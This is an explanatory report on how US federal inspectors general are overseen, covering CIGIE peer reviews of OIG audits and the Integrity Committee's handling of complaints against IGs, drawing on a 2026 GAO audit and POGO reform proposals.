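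The office's passing peer review is consistent with GAO's critique because the two mostly covered different work. GAO did not test the office's Yellow Book audits because the peer reviewers were doing so at the same time, and it saw signs that the audit work was improving. Most of its criticisms concerned planning, staffing and internal policies, which the audit reviewers did not have to judge. Joseph Cuffari, who became IG in July 2019 and later faced a misconduct case, told Congress that the problems he inherited included work below CIGIE's standards.

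GAO also found that the office issued management alerts, "lessons learned" reports and other products that followed neither the Yellow Book nor the Blue Book. Peer reviews generally do not cover such work. Of 191 reports GAO checked from fiscal 2018 to 2020, 33 did not properly cite any professional standard.

In at least two cases, auditors set out to do a Yellow Book audit, but their managers thought the work had not met that standard and published it under the more flexible inspection standards. This was more honest than claiming to have met the Yellow Book. But it also removes the weakest audits from the pool that audit reviewers sample, so an office's rating could improve even if its work did not.

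In October 2010, NASA's OIG gave the State Department's OIG a rating of pass with deficiencies, mainly over the procedures of a unit that worked on the Middle East. State OIG replied that it would turn the unit's Yellow Book reports into "assessment reports".

### What a pass establishes

A pass applies to the office's system and does not mean that any particular report is right. Rymer explained that a review team would have to redo the audit to judge that, which would be inefficient and probably impossible.

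A poor rating does not mean that an office's conclusions are wrong. The three State Department reports that NASA's reviewers tested contained ten recommendations, and the department had agreed with all ten and fully carried out nine. The department's agreement is weak evidence that the audits were sound, because managers may accept a recommendation for other reasons, but it suggests that an audit can be useful even if the auditors documented it badly.

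Reviewers also do not ask whether the office did enough work. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that OIGs in the cabinet departments had lost an average of more than 19 percent of their staff since December 2024, and that five had issued at least 30 percent fewer audit reports. All of these offices can still pass if their remaining reports are well documented and properly supervised. An office may even pass more easily if it drops its most contentious audits, because those often involve incomplete records and uncooperative officials.

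SIGAR's management review shows that peers can examine an office's choice of subjects if asked. The reviewers interviewed officials and congressional staff who used SIGAR's reports and checked whether it had ranked its subjects by risk. But the Silver Book gave them no basis for a verdict of compliance or noncompliance, so they could only make suggestions. If ratings covered the choice of audits, one IG could also mark down another for its priorities, which may be why the standards leave that choice to each office.

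### The temptation to go easy

Peer reviewers have several reasons to be lenient. CIGIE's ban on swapping reviews stops two offices from trading good ratings directly, but every office gets reviewed and benefits if reviewers generally overlook small failings. Senator Claire McCaskill, a former Missouri state auditor who had lent her staff to peer reviews, told the Senate hearing that auditors are very conservative by nature, and even more so when they judge their peers.

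A strict review also takes more work. Reviewers who decide on a pass have no deficiencies to describe and probably no rebuttal to write. They also have to put their own audits on hold while they are away. When CIGIE asked offices about the peer review programme, one respondent wrote that supplying staff for it was generally not a high priority and that offices often saw it as a "necessary nuisance".

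SIGAR ran into a lot of trouble over its critical 2013 review of the OIG of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal insurer of private pensions. The Federal Communications Commission's OIG had done the previous review and given the office what PBGC OIG's *External Peer Review of PBGC Office of Inspector General's Quality Control System* called "the highest possible peer review rating". SIGAR's team examined the only two performance audits the office had done in three years and found deficiencies in planning, reporting and quality control.

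The pension office's IG, Rebecca Anne Batts, disputed most of this. In *PBGC-OIG's Independence*, a memorandum to SIGAR's head, Batts (2013) complained that the final report contained new criticism her office had had no chance to answer, and that SIGAR had not let her see its working papers. They also disagreed over a footnote in the 2007 Yellow Book requiring people who review an audit report to be independent, just like those who do the audit. Batts had called this standard "no longer relevant" because the next edition omitted the footnote, but SIGAR took her to mean that reviewers no longer needed to be independent. Batts admitted that her wording had been imprecise, but the full sentence she quotes supports her narrower meaning, and her office's manual required supervisors to be independent.

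In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had raised the matter, SIGAR (2013) stood by its criticism. It had since let the pension office see its papers, except for the staff interviews, which it removed because employees feared retaliation from their managers. SIGAR also said that Rymer, still chair of the Audit Committee, had read the draft and found it "well-supported". By then the two offices had argued for more than two months about a review of two audits, and other offices could reasonably have concluded that writing a mild report was less trouble.

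Reviewers can be too strict as well as too lenient. One office told CIGIE that reviewers sometimes treat any process different from their own as a breach of the standards. Researchers have studied the strictness of peer reviewers more closely among private accountants than among IGs.

### What restrains a lenient reviewer

One safeguard is that reviewers use the same checklists for every office, so a reviewer who wants to overlook a missing supervisory check has to record a false answer or explain the gap away. Reviewers must also keep their working papers until the next cycle, when a new team could compare its results with the old ones. But when SIGAR asked for the records of the Federal Communications Commission's review of the pension office, the earlier reviewer replied that there were none. No one can therefore tell whether the pension office's work got worse or the earlier reviewers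 were too generous.

Published reports let outsiders apply pressure. McCaskill's subcommittee used the SIGAR reviews to question Fields under oath, and Grassley wrote to Batts after SIGAR's critical report. A report that gives a pass is typically short and offers little to question. Letters of comment are more informative, and SIGAR's *Peer Review* page includes the ones from its 2016, 2019 and 2022 audit reviews. Publication times also vary. Batts pointed out in 2013 that there was no fixed deadline for posting a review. Semiannual reports also carry the results, and according to the Partnership for Public Service, cabinet department OIGs took twice as long on average to release them in the second half of fiscal 2025.

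Reviewers also have an incentive to be thorough because IGs depend on a reputation for careful work. If an office that has just passed turns out to have serious problems, its last reviewer looks careless, and IGs who lead CIGIE's committees do their reviews while their colleagues watch. But a reviewer is embarrassed only if the problems become public, and SIGAR left the missing records out of its review of the pension office. It disclosed them only in the letter to Grassley, where it called their absence "especially troubling".

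One office that answered CIGIE's questions suggested that a single team, drawn from several OIGs, carry out all or most of each year's reviews. Such a team could compare many offices directly, and no single office would be responsible for a harsh verdict. Other respondents expected mixed teams to be slower, more expensive and harder to coordinate, and some thought small offices would gain nothing from them. CIGIE has occasionally used mixed teams. Its *Peer Review Schedule 2012* lists "ad hoc" council teams as the most recent reviewers of SIGAR and the Tennessee Valley Authority's OIG, but a single office as the next reviewer of each.

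## How a complaint against an inspector general is screened

Anyone can complain to the Integrity Committee by email or through a form on its website, and the committee receives thousands of complaints each year. One staff member sets most of them aside, and the committee closes most of the rest without an investigation.

### Origins and membership

According to CIGIE's *Report Government Fraud, Waste & Abuse* page, the committee named in President Clinton's 1996 order worked under the two earlier presidential councils. The Inspector General Reform Act of October 14, 2008, established the committee in law.

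The FBI's representative on the council automatically chaired the Integrity Committee until 2016, according to *From Sleeping Dogs to Watchdogs*, a set of reform proposals from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). In 2009 the committee had its web page on the FBI's site and met once a quarter. POGO had objected that an FBI chair might put criminal cases ahead of ethical misconduct. Congress changed the rule in a law of December 16, 2016, and the members now elect one of the IGs among them as chair for two years. The committee's practical ties to the FBI lasted longer. An old CIGIE page that names the Labor Department's IG as chair still gives a room at FBI headquarters as the mailing address for complaints.

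The next change concerned transparency. Some members of Congress thought the committee's investigations were slow and opaque, including one then under way into the Homeland Security IG, the Congressional Research Service reports. In response, Congress added new rules to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, which became law on December 23, 2022:

- CIGIE must report on the committee's work every six months instead of once a year, starting in May 2023. The report must give the reason for closing each allegation that the committee did not refer for investigation.
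- When the committee closes a complaint from a member of Congress without referring it, the chair has 60 days to explain how the committee evaluated it. The explanation goes to the senior member of each party on the House and Senate oversight committees.
- If the committee asks for more time to decide on an allegation, it must tell Congress how long it has already spent.

These rules are easy to miss because Congress re-enacted the Inspector General Act four days later, using its text from October 2021. The main text of the U.S. Code's *Establishment of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency* therefore still requires an annual report, and the newer rules appear in a note beneath it.

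The committee has six members: four IGs whom the CIGIE chair appoints, the FBI official who sits on the council, and the Director of the Office of Government Ethics or the Director's designee. The four IGs must include both establishment and designated federal entity IGs. CIGIE's *Integrity Committee* page lists T. March Bell, the IG at the Department of Health and Human Services, as the current chair. The other three IGs come from the Small Business Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Farm Credit Administration, the only designated federal entity among them. The head of the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section is the committee's legal adviser.

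### Who and what the committee can examine

Covered persons are IGs, their senior staff and the two top officials of the Office of Special Counsel, including anyone serving in an acting capacity. According to CIGIE's *Guidance and FAQs*, the committee may also act on a complaint about someone who has left one of these posts if the alleged wrongdoing took place while they held it.

Each IG sends the committee's chair a list of designated posts every year. An IG could keep a senior aide outside the committee's jurisdiction by leaving the aide's post off the list, unless the aide reports directly to the IG.

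Under the U.S. Code, an IG must send the committee an allegation against a senior aide only if no other executive agency can take the matter and an internal inquiry would be unfeasible or might not look objective. The IG decides whether an internal inquiry would be feasible and look objective. If the IG decides that it would, the committee may never hear of the allegation unless someone else reports it.

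The committee can examine mismanagement or waste only if it is gross, and a breach of law, rule or regulation only if it is substantial. It may therefore be unable to examine an IG for running a disorganised office or making a poor purchase.

CIGIE gives two made-up examples of allegations that would qualify. In one, an IG orders more than $20,000 of supplies and takes them home for a spouse's business. In the other, an acting deputy IG removes unflattering information about the agency head from an audit report, over the auditors' objections, because she wants the agency head to appoint her as the permanent IG.

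### From the inbox to the meeting

The complaint about the acting deputy would first reach the committee's programme manager, a CIGIE staff member who runs the committee's daily work. The manager reads incoming complaints and picks out those that involve covered persons. An acting deputy IG is a covered person, so the manager would give the complaint a case number, acknowledge it and forward it to the Allegation Review Group.

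This group consists of a lawyer for the committee, a representative of the Office of Special Counsel and a representative of the Justice Department's public integrity prosecutors. The prosecutors look for possible crimes, and the Office of Special Counsel looks for prohibited personnel practices. The Office of Special Counsel's representative must step aside if the complaint concerns the Special Counsel or the deputy.

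The edited audit report probably involves neither a crime nor a personnel practice, so the case would go to the committee. If the acting deputy had also demoted an auditor for objecting, the Office of Special Counsel could have taken up the demotion. The committee would still have discussed the case, because the programme manager puts every case on the next meeting's agenda, even if another agency has accepted it. The committee's chair may also investigate at the same time as the other agency.

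The committee meets about every three weeks. The manager prepares a summary of each case, and one of the committee's lawyers analyses the legal questions. The members can then close the case, ask the complainant for more information, ask the covered person to respond, or refer the allegation to the chair for investigation.

A covered person who receives a request for a response has 20 days to reply, unless the chair grants an extension. The reply can end the matter if it shows that, in CIGIE's words, "no reasonable person" would expect further fact-finding to establish misconduct. If the acting deputy produced emails in which the audit's supervisor had already called the deleted passage unsupported, the committee would probably close the case. If her account and the auditors' still conflicted on an important point, the committee should refer the case, since its policy is to investigate when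 disputed facts raise substantial questions of wrongdoing. The committee can also start an investigation without first requesting a response, according to CIGIE's *Generic Process for Incoming Allegations*.

The Integrity Committee may tell complainants that it has received, referred or closed their complaint, and it sometimes asks them for more information, but it tells them nothing else about a pending case. People may complain anonymously, but the committee then cannot ask them questions or tell them the outcome.

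### The 217-day clock

The statute sets a time limit for each stage:

| Stage | Limit | If the committee needs longer |
|---|---|---|
| The Allegation Review Group decides where the allegation should go | 7 days | No provision for an extension |
| The committee decides whether to refer it to the chair for investigation | 30 days | 30 more days, with a written explanation to Congress |
| The chair completes the investigation | 150 days | Notice to Congress, then a briefing every 30 days |
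| The committee assesses the report and sends it, with recommendations, to the President or agency head | 30 days | The limit applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| **Total** | **217 days** | |

The total covers an allegation that proceeds to a report. If the committee closes the case at its first review, only the first two stages apply, which take 37 days. Extending the second stage would bring the full total to 247 days.

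The committee's own policies allow the Allegation Review Group seven business days, which usually means at least nine days on the calendar.

The committee has 30 days to make its decision, which can be too few even if everyone works promptly. A case that arrives just after one meeting can wait three weeks for the next. If the members then ask the covered person for a response, the 20 days allowed for replying end after the deadline. In that case, the committee has to request an extension, do without the response or miss the deadline.

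Under the statute, missing a deadline neither closes a case nor forces an investigation. The deadlines serve mainly to involve Congress when the committee is late.

### 16,245 complaints and 15 investigations

According to GAO's 2026 audit, the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025. From these, the programme manager forwarded 460 cases to the Allegation Review Group, so fewer than 3 in 100 complaints became cases. The committee completed 15 investigations in the same period, about one for every 30 cases.

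The ratios are poor evidence that IGs go easy on one another. The form is open to the public, and many people use it to complain about someone other than a covered person. For example, someone whose benefits claim has gone wrong may write to any official address with "Inspector General" on it. The committee cannot act on such a complaint, however serious it is. GAO does not break down the 15,785 complaints that went no further, so nobody outside the committee knows how many were outside its jurisdiction, how many were baseless and how many deserved a closer look.

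The committee had good reason not to investigate some of the 460 cases. Another agency may have resolved the matter or still be working on it, or the covered person's response may have settled it.

GAO counted investigations that ended in the period, whenever they began, so the 15 investigations did not necessarily all come from the 460 cases. The five that GAO examined in detail took between 427 and 1,246 days. If the others took at least as long as the quickest of these, any that ended before December 2021 must have begun before the period did. Complaints from 2024 that led to an investigation would mostly still have been open when the count stopped in March 2025.

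A better test of leniency would be to have someone independent reread a sample of the rejected complaints and judge whether the committee should have pursued them, which GAO's audit did not do.

### What GAO tested

Four members of the House, including the chairman of its oversight committee, asked GAO to assess how the Integrity Committee works. GAO conducted its audit from October 2024 to March 2026, comparing the committee's handling of complaints with its published policies and its internal standards for staff. The auditors also interviewed staff, committee members and the outside representatives on the Allegation Review Group. To protect its independence, GAO left out any matter involving its own OIG.

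To study intake and review, GAO took the list of 460 cases and excluded two, for reasons that included a classified matter. It drew a random sample of 80 from the remaining 458, then dropped one that was outside the audit's scope. Estimates from the other 79 apply to all the opened cases, generally within 10 percentage points either way.

Every case in the sample had already passed the programme manager's first sorting, so GAO can describe what happened to those cases but cannot estimate how often the manager wrongly set a complaint aside. The sample also happened to include no case that the committee had referred for investigation, so GAO's findings on timing cover only cases closed without a referral.

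#### One person's judgment

The committee's internal standards define a frivolous complaint as one so irrelevant and unsupported that it is not worth considering. The programme manager moves these complaints to a "Frivolous" subfolder of the mailbox, and a lawyer for the committee is supposed to confirm that they belong there.

GAO found that the lawyers had not been doing the required check. They explained that in January 2021 the committee's chair had let the programme manager decide alone which complaints were frivolous. Nobody documented the change or amended the standards. The programme manager therefore made these decisions without the check for about 50 of the 54 months in GAO's audit.

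Officials told GAO that they defer to the chair's preference. The lawyers added that meeting agendas include some information about frivolous correspondence, so a member can ask for more. This is a weak substitute, because a member would have to spot a problem from a brief entry.

Other offices do more at the screening stage. At the Defense Department's OIG, investigators and managers review complaints against senior officials, and the office's leaders decide what to do with them. At the Agriculture Department's OIG, hotline analysts review complaints first, then managers review them before the office opens a case. GAO chose these two offices for comparison because they do similar work, so they may not be typical.

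The committee has a much smaller staff to do the sorting, with three full-time employees (the programme manager and two lawyers) and a lawyer on loan. At about 300 complaints a month, the manager has to read roughly 14 every working day. The missing check matters because a sorting mistake is hard to discover later. A complainant whose email went into the wrong folder may assume that the committee looked into it.

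GAO recommended that a lawyer review potentially frivolous complaints and record the conclusion. CIGIE accepted this and the audit's seven other recommendations.

#### Late reviews and spoken advice

GAO estimated that 24 percent of opened cases met every requirement for opening and timing. The other 76 percent missed at least one, and some missed several. Among the cases that missed at least one:

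- In 49 percent, the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel took more than seven business days to decide whether to forward the case to the committee.
- In 46 percent, the committee's lawyers did not write a legal analysis at least seven days before the meeting.
- In 14 percent, letters about the committee's decision went out late. In most of these cases, staff took 12 days or more to finish the letter, when the limit is seven.
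- In 11 percent, the case did not reach the committee at the next meeting after the Allegation Review Group had made its decision.

Delays most often came from the two agencies outside the IG community whose participation is meant to make the process more independent. The committee cannot order prosecutors to work faster, but it can record when they are late and tell Congress.

The committee can prevent missing analyses, which affect its decisions more than a late letter does. Members who have a written analysis a week before a meeting can check it against the complaint. If they first hear it at the meeting, they are more likely to accept the lawyer's view. The lawyers told GAO that the chair had accepted spoken briefings in 2019, and that in 2022 a chair had allowed them whenever the lawyer on the case thought them more efficient. This seems reasonable for a complaint with an obvious answer,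 but GAO again received no evidence that anyone had recorded the change. For other missed deadlines, the lawyers cited oversights, complaints that arrived shortly before a meeting, bulky supporting material and the need for more information.

#### Recusals

The committee did better at documenting its cases. GAO estimated that 92 percent of opened cases met all the documentation requirements. The most common gap was a case summary that did not record that a member had stepped aside because of a conflict of interest. GAO estimated that this happened in 4 percent of cases, but with a sample of 79, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent.

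GAO worried that members who did not know about a recusal might discuss the allegation with the recused colleague. According to the committee's lawyers, staff record recusals in the meeting minutes instead, as the published policies require, and the practice changed in March 2024. They also said a new case management system lets staff block a recused member's access to the complaint. If it works as they described, the system protects a case better than noting the recusal in a summary would. GAO did not report that any recused member had taken part in a decision, so the finding is evidence of poor records more than of conflicts of interest.

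The committee informally changed how it handled frivolous complaints, legal briefings and recusal records, so its practice moved away from its written standards and only the people involved knew. Auditors in an OIG would criticise an agency for this. CIGIE's *Integrity Committee Process and Policies* page lists the published rules as a 2018 document with addenda from March 2021 and March 2026.

### Should peers decide which complaints go forward?

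POGO argues that the problem lies in the committee's membership. IGs on the committee decide whether fellow IGs should face an investigation, and POGO calls the resulting challenge to their impartiality "an inescapable truth". Recusal rules help when a member has a particular conflict, but they do not remove a general sympathy for colleagues who do the same difficult job. OIGs also work together, as the State and Defense Departments' offices often do, so one may seem compromised when it judges the other.

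POGO's main example of a screening failure is the case of Jennifer Costello, a former deputy IG at the Department of Homeland Security. *The Intercept* reported in 2021 that the committee had not opened an investigation into any complaint against her. She had allegedly tried to become acting IG by disparaging the man in the post and leaking information. She and the department's new IG, Joseph Cuffari, later accused each other of misconduct. In 2020 his office hired a law firm to investigate Costello and two other senior staff. The public learned of this only because reporters obtained the firm's report through a Freedom of Information Act request.

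POGO concludes that the committee misunderstood its mandate, since a deputy IG is a covered person. That alone does not show a mistake, because a complaint about a covered person must still meet the threshold for an investigation. Cuffari, one of the parties to the dispute, also headed the office that hired the law firm. The committee may have had good reasons to close the complaints, or it may have let a colleague off. The case is a stronger argument for telling Congress why complaints are closed than for removing peers from the committee.

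A complaint against Steve Linick, the State Department's IG, shows how peers can help screen allegations. Brian Bulatao, a senior official at the department, alleged that Linick had promised to refer an inquiry into a leaked draft report to CIGIE but instead "hand-picked" the acting IG at the Defense Department to do it. Bulatao and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the allegation to justify Linick's removal. The committee found the allegation too weak to investigate. It saw nothing improper in asking another IG's office to look into the leak and found that the acting Defense IG had no conflict of interest.

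People who run OIGs could judge the complaint quickly because they know how requests for help between IGs usually work. If the department had screened the complaint, it would have been judging its own accusation. But IGs may be inclined to approve of asking one another for help, because they all do it. The committee's view also did Linick little practical good, because he had already lost his job.

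Having other inspectors general review complaints protects an IG from an agency head better than from the President, who can dismiss three of the four IGs now on the committee.

Outsiders hold two of the three places on the Allegation Review Group and two of the six on the Integrity Committee. But they normally consider only the complaints that the programme manager forwards, which were 460 out of 16,245 in GAO's audit. Adding more outsiders to either body would not help a valid complaint that the manager had mistakenly classified as frivolous.

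POGO wanted Congress and CIGIE to make several changes:

- **A retired member.** A retired IG or deputy IG would join the committee as its seventh member for two to four years and also sit on the Allegation Review Group. A retired IG would know the work and would no longer have an office for colleagues to review, though old friendships might remain. The committee still has six members.
- **Regular audits.** GAO would audit the committee's investigations every two years. POGO noted that GAO had last examined the process in 2009, 17 years before the 2026 audit.
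- **Reasons for decisions.** The Allegation Review Group would send Congress a confidential monthly report explaining why it had not advanced any complaint that was not frivolous. The committee would also explain each decision to investigate or not. The 2022 law went part of the way by requiring reasons for closures in the semiannual reports.
- **Designated investigators.** The five largest OIGs would take on the committee's investigations in a fixed rotation. An office could decline only if it had a conflict, and it would have to explain itself in writing.
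- **Names and money.** The committee would publish the names of people it found to have committed misconduct, along with the discipline it recommended. Congress would fund CIGIE directly and set aside part of the money for the committee.

Elsewhere POGO has praised the committee for becoming more open, citing the 2021 addendum to its policies. Most of the proposals deal with what happens after a complaint becomes a case. Regular audits could also show whether the programme manager sorts complaints fairly, but only if GAO sampled the "Frivolous" folder as well as the cases the committee opened.

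## How the Integrity Committee investigates and decides

When the Integrity Committee refers an allegation for investigation, the law puts its chair in charge. But the chair also runs another office, and CIGIE employs no investigators, so the committee asks a council member's office to investigate on its behalf. This office, called the assisting OIG, interviews witnesses and gathers records, and the committee decides what the evidence proves.

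### Choosing an assisting OIG

Under the committee's policies, as GAO summarises them, CIGIE should keep a list of OIGs that can take on these investigations and rotate the work so that no office does an unfair share. Where possible, the assisting OIG should be about the same size as the office of the person under investigation. The size rule does not apply to OIGs with fewer than 50 employees, which would struggle to spare a team.

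Congress added a stricter rule in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. If the person under investigation works for an establishment OIG, only another establishment OIG may investigate. For example, if the committee refers a case against an acting deputy IG at a cabinet department, one of the other 32 establishment offices would have to investigate it. The rule keeps a small office with an IG appointed by an agency head from having to investigate a much larger and more powerful one. It also shrinks the pool of possible investigators.

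The pool was already small in practice. Committee officials told GAO they had trouble finding offices that would lend staff and treat the committee's cases as a high priority. If the committee has to look for volunteers, the rotation probably does not work as written. POGO's proposal to make the five largest OIGs take turns would end the search for volunteers, but those few offices would then do most of the investigations of their peers.

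### The agreement and the evidence

CIGIE and the assisting OIG sign a memorandum of understanding, as two offices do before a peer review. The main terms are:

- The committee's chair has "full control and direction" of the investigation.
- The assisting OIG follows CIGIE's Quality Standards for Investigations and reports on its progress every 30 days.
- A deputy IG or other senior official at the assisting OIG personally checks that the final draft meets the standards.
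- If the investigators come across other noncriminal misconduct, they bring it to the chair.
- CIGIE reimburses the assisting OIG for its actual costs, including labour, travel and transcripts.

The investigators then collect evidence from the IG's office. CIGIE's *Integrity Committee Access* (2021), an addendum to the committee's policies, requires the IG to give them full and timely access to all the records and witnesses the committee considers necessary. In the acting deputy's case, they would want the drafts of the audit report, her emails with the agency head and interviews with the auditors who objected.

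When the investigators finish, they write a report, and the subject has 10 days to respond to it. This is half the time a covered person gets to answer the original complaint, even though the report may draw on a year or more of work.

The committee's members then review the report and the response with their lawyers. They first ask whether a preponderance of the evidence proves the facts in the report, meaning that the facts are more likely true than not. If so, they ask whether those facts give a reasonable basis to conclude that the person committed a particular kind of wrongdoing. For example, emails might prove that the acting deputy deleted the passage, but the members would still have to decide whether deleting it undermined her office's independence.

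The Integrity Committee needs less proof to find that an individual committed misconduct than peer reviewers need to find a deficiency in an office's investigations, for which CIGIE requires "clear and convincing evidence."

The committee must report its findings whether or not it substantiated the allegations. In the reports GAO examined, the assisting OIG's report appeared as an appendix.

### Five investigations

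GAO examined five of the committee's 15 completed investigations in detail. It chose them by judgment to include subjects from establishment, designated federal entity and legislative branch offices, and both substantiated and unsubstantiated allegations, so the results cannot be generalised to the other ten. Two reviewers read each file separately and settled their differences, and a third checked the result. They assessed whether the committee had followed its rules, not whether its conclusions were correct.

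None of the five met the 150-day limit. The quickest took 427 days and the slowest 1,246, almost three and a half years. GAO chose the cases for variety, not for slowness, so the other ten probably did not all meet the deadline, but the sample cannot show how many did.

Each assisting OIG owed the committee a monthly update, and none of them sent all of theirs:

| Investigation | Updates due | Updates missing |
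|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 32 | 9 |
| 5 | 17 | 8 |
| **Total** | **90** | **37** |

These updates are the main contact between the committee and its investigators before the draft report arrives. Officials told GAO that they could not force an assisting OIG to send updates. In one of the five investigations, the committee's staff asked for a missing update.

The table also suggests that the assisting OIGs do not account for all of the delay. The office in the third investigation owed only seven monthly updates, but even the shortest investigation lasted 14 months, so at least half of the third investigation probably passed before the office began work or after it submitted its report. The longest investigation lasted about 41 months, and no office owed more than 32 updates. The committee may have spent the remaining months looking for a willing office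 or discussing the draft, but GAO did not break down the time by stage.

The committee failed to send Congress 10 of the 73 updates it owed on these late investigations. Its lawyers said that most of the omissions were inadvertent, but they could not explain those in one investigation. The committee sent the other 63 updates but received only 53 from its own investigators, so some of what it sent Congress may have contained little new information.

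Slow investigations can also change the committee's findings. In one of the five cases, the committee excused an official's lack of candour because the investigation took place four years after the events. Some of those years may have passed before anyone complained, but each further month makes it harder to tell whether an official lied or forgot. Officials who did nothing wrong also have to work under suspicion for more than a year.

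### Who checks the assisting OIG

CIGIE's standards call for independent investigators and a proper plan. In the five files, GAO found no record that the committee had verified the investigators' independence or reviewed their plans. OIGs often work together, so someone should have asked whether the investigators knew the person they were investigating, though the missing records don't show that any investigator had a conflict of interest.

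Committee officials said they had no control over which staff an assisting OIG assigned and had to trust it to follow the standards. They expected peer review to provide a check. The assisting OIG would include the committee's case among the closed cases that peer reviewers sample, and would tell the committee if the reviewers picked it. The committee's lawyers told GAO they had never received such a notice. The committee had no way to ensure its cases were in the pool, and no process for reading the peer review results of the offices it used.

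The arrangement could hardly have worked even if every office had followed it. At an office that closes 400 cases a year, a committee case has roughly a one in three chance of closing in the year that reviewers sample. If they choose the minimum of 30 cases at random, a committee case closed that year has about a one in 13 chance of selection, so the overall chance is about one in 40. With only 15 investigations in four and a half years, the committee could easily have received no notices from large offices that were following the arrangement. Reviewers read every case at the smallest offices, but those offices are less likely to have investigators to lend.

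A good rating would also be weak evidence about the committee's case, because it would rest mainly on the office's ordinary work, much of which involves fraud by contractors and beneficiaries. Investigating whether an IG bullied staff or softened an audit takes different skills.

The committee could fix much of this with little effort. CIGIE already receives the peer reviewers' letters on each office's investigations, so the committee could read the latest ones before it chooses an assisting OIG. CIGIE could also require reviewers to read every Integrity Committee case that an office has closed since its last review. There are only about three such investigations a year across all the offices, so this would add little work. CIGIE's *Quality Standards for Investigations* (2025) cover administrative investigations as well as criminal and civil ones, so reviewers would have a standard to apply.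 Their findings would usually come too late for the person investigated, but investigators would have more reason to document a case well if they knew that a peer would read the file.

The committee also has more power over an ongoing investigation than its officials suggested. The memorandum gives the chair full control, including the power to review the investigation's status at any time. The chair could ask for the investigators' names and a copy of their plan before signing, and could call when an update does not arrive. The harder problem is that the assisting OIG is doing the committee a favour, and may be unwilling to help again if the chair pushes too hard.

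### What investigations cost

The committee spent $1.2 million on investigations in fiscal 2023, compared with a planned $800,000. From 2024 CIGIE planned for $1.3 million, to allow for a growing number of complaints and investigations. The committee completes about three investigations a year, which suggests that each costs a few hundred thousand dollars, although a year's spending also covers cases that are still open.

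The committee pays these bills with little scrutiny. In two of the five investigations, the committee's records gave the assisting OIG's labour costs only as quarterly totals, without hours, pay rates or grades. In a third, the assisting OIG sent a letter with only the total. In the other two, the assisting OIGs listed hours and hourly rates. The committee approved every request without recording any review, and its lawyers said that it had never refused to pay an assisting OIG.

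GAO did not identify any improper payment among the five, but it was concerned that the committee would not notice one. The bills also give the committee one of its few means of pressure. For instance, it could withhold payment until an office had sent its monthly updates. That would not solve the shortage of willing offices, because reimbursement covers the cost of investigators but does not replace them while they are away from their own cases.

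### When the committee and its investigators disagree

In four of the five investigations, the committee's final report differed from the assisting OIG's conclusions.

In two of the four cases, the committee cleared an official whom the investigators had found at fault. In one of them, the investigators concluded that the official had not been candid with them and that this substantiated an allegation of inappropriate conduct. The committee attributed the lack of candour to the four years that had passed. The investigators and the committee had also interpreted the law differently, but the committee did not discuss the difference in its report.

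In the other case, the investigators concluded that an official had more likely than not abused their authority and engaged in inappropriate conduct. The committee found neither allegation substantiated, and did not explain its finding or why it disagreed with its investigators.

The remaining differences were in how the committee presented its result. One assisting OIG had divided an allegation into several parts, found one substantiated and most unsubstantiated, and concluded that the whole allegation was substantiated in part. The committee presented the substantiated part as the whole allegation and called it fully substantiated, so anyone who read only the final report would have thought worse of the official than the investigators did. The committee's lawyers told GAO that the committee did not make partial findings.

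In the last case, the investigators examined four allegations and substantiated one. The committee agreed with that finding and did not mention the other three allegations. Its lawyers said it had never assigned those three to the assisting OIG. Under the memorandum, the investigators were supposed to bring any additional misconduct to the chair, but the file did not show whether they had done so or what the chair had decided. The appendix of the final report therefore included three allegations against the official on which the committee had not ruled.

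The committee contradicted its investigators on an official's guilt in only two of the five cases, both times in the official's favour. Two cases are too few to show that the committee is lenient, and it may have had good reasons. But critics already suspect that IGs protect one another, and clearing an official without explanation gives them no reason to think otherwise.

#### When overruling makes sense

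The committee needs the power to overrule its investigators. A different office may investigate each case, and one office may call something an abuse of authority that another would call poor management. Only the committee sees all the cases, so it is best placed to apply the same standard to each. Its decision should generally stand when it agrees with the investigators about the facts but disagrees about whether they amount to misconduct.

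The committee has a weaker case for overruling its investigators when the dispute is about whether someone told the truth, because the investigators questioned the witness and the committee's members have only the file. Appeals courts usually defer to trial judges on credibility for the same reason. Suppose the investigators did not believe the acting deputy when she denied discussing the permanent job with the agency head. The committee should not accept her denial unless it can point to specific evidence, such as a calendar showing that they never met.

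The dispute over the official's candour involved questions of both law and fact. The committee could reasonably overrule the investigators on what legally counts as a lack of candour. Whether the official had forgotten or was hiding something was closer to a question of fact, and the investigators also knew that four years had passed. A good explanation would have made clear which question decided the case.

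When the committee disagrees with its investigators, it should state what they concluded, say whether the disagreement is about the facts, the law or the weight of the evidence, and cite the evidence it found more persuasive. It should also rule on every allegation in the investigators' report. This would often take only a few paragraphs.

The appointing authority needs those paragraphs most. An agency head who receives two conflicting conclusions in the same document can pick the more convenient one, citing the investigators' finding of misconduct to justify removing an IG or the committee's clearance to justify keeping one. GAO warned that conflicting reports could lead officials to take the wrong action or fail to take the right one.

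#### Reports without conclusions

During the audit, the committee's lawyers did not accept that the differences were a problem, saying the final report was a clear determination of the matter. But the committee has since told assisting OIGs to submit "fact-only" reports, which leave out any view on whether an allegation is substantiated.

The new practice gives the appointing authority a single verdict, which makes sense for a committee that has to apply one standard to many offices, but it also hides disagreement. The committee twice cleared officials against its investigators' advice, and readers know this only because the investigators had written down their conclusions. Under the new practice, the committee could do so again without the final report showing it.

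The change may also weaken the subject's right to respond. The subject used to see the investigators' conclusions and had 10 days to answer them. With a fact-only report, the subject can dispute the facts but may not learn how the committee interprets them until after it decides. The committee could solve both problems by sending the subject its draft findings and keeping the investigators' views in a confidential memorandum that congressional committees could request.

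GAO found that the committee had not written the change into its policies, which still told assisting OIGs to include their conclusions.

### Investigators on the payroll

The Defense and Agriculture Departments' OIGs, which GAO compared with the committee on intake, also differ from it in having specially trained investigators for cases against senior officials.

| | Integrity Committee | Defense Department OIG | Agriculture Department OIG |
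|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | An assisting OIG | Its own unit, or another Defense Department body such as a military service's IG | Its own unit |
| Supervision | Monthly updates from the assisting OIG | Frequent updates to the office's leaders | Frequent briefings and close oversight by managers |
| Publication | Final report, with the assisting OIG's report attached | Generally posts reports of substantiated cases | Summaries in its semiannual report to Congress |

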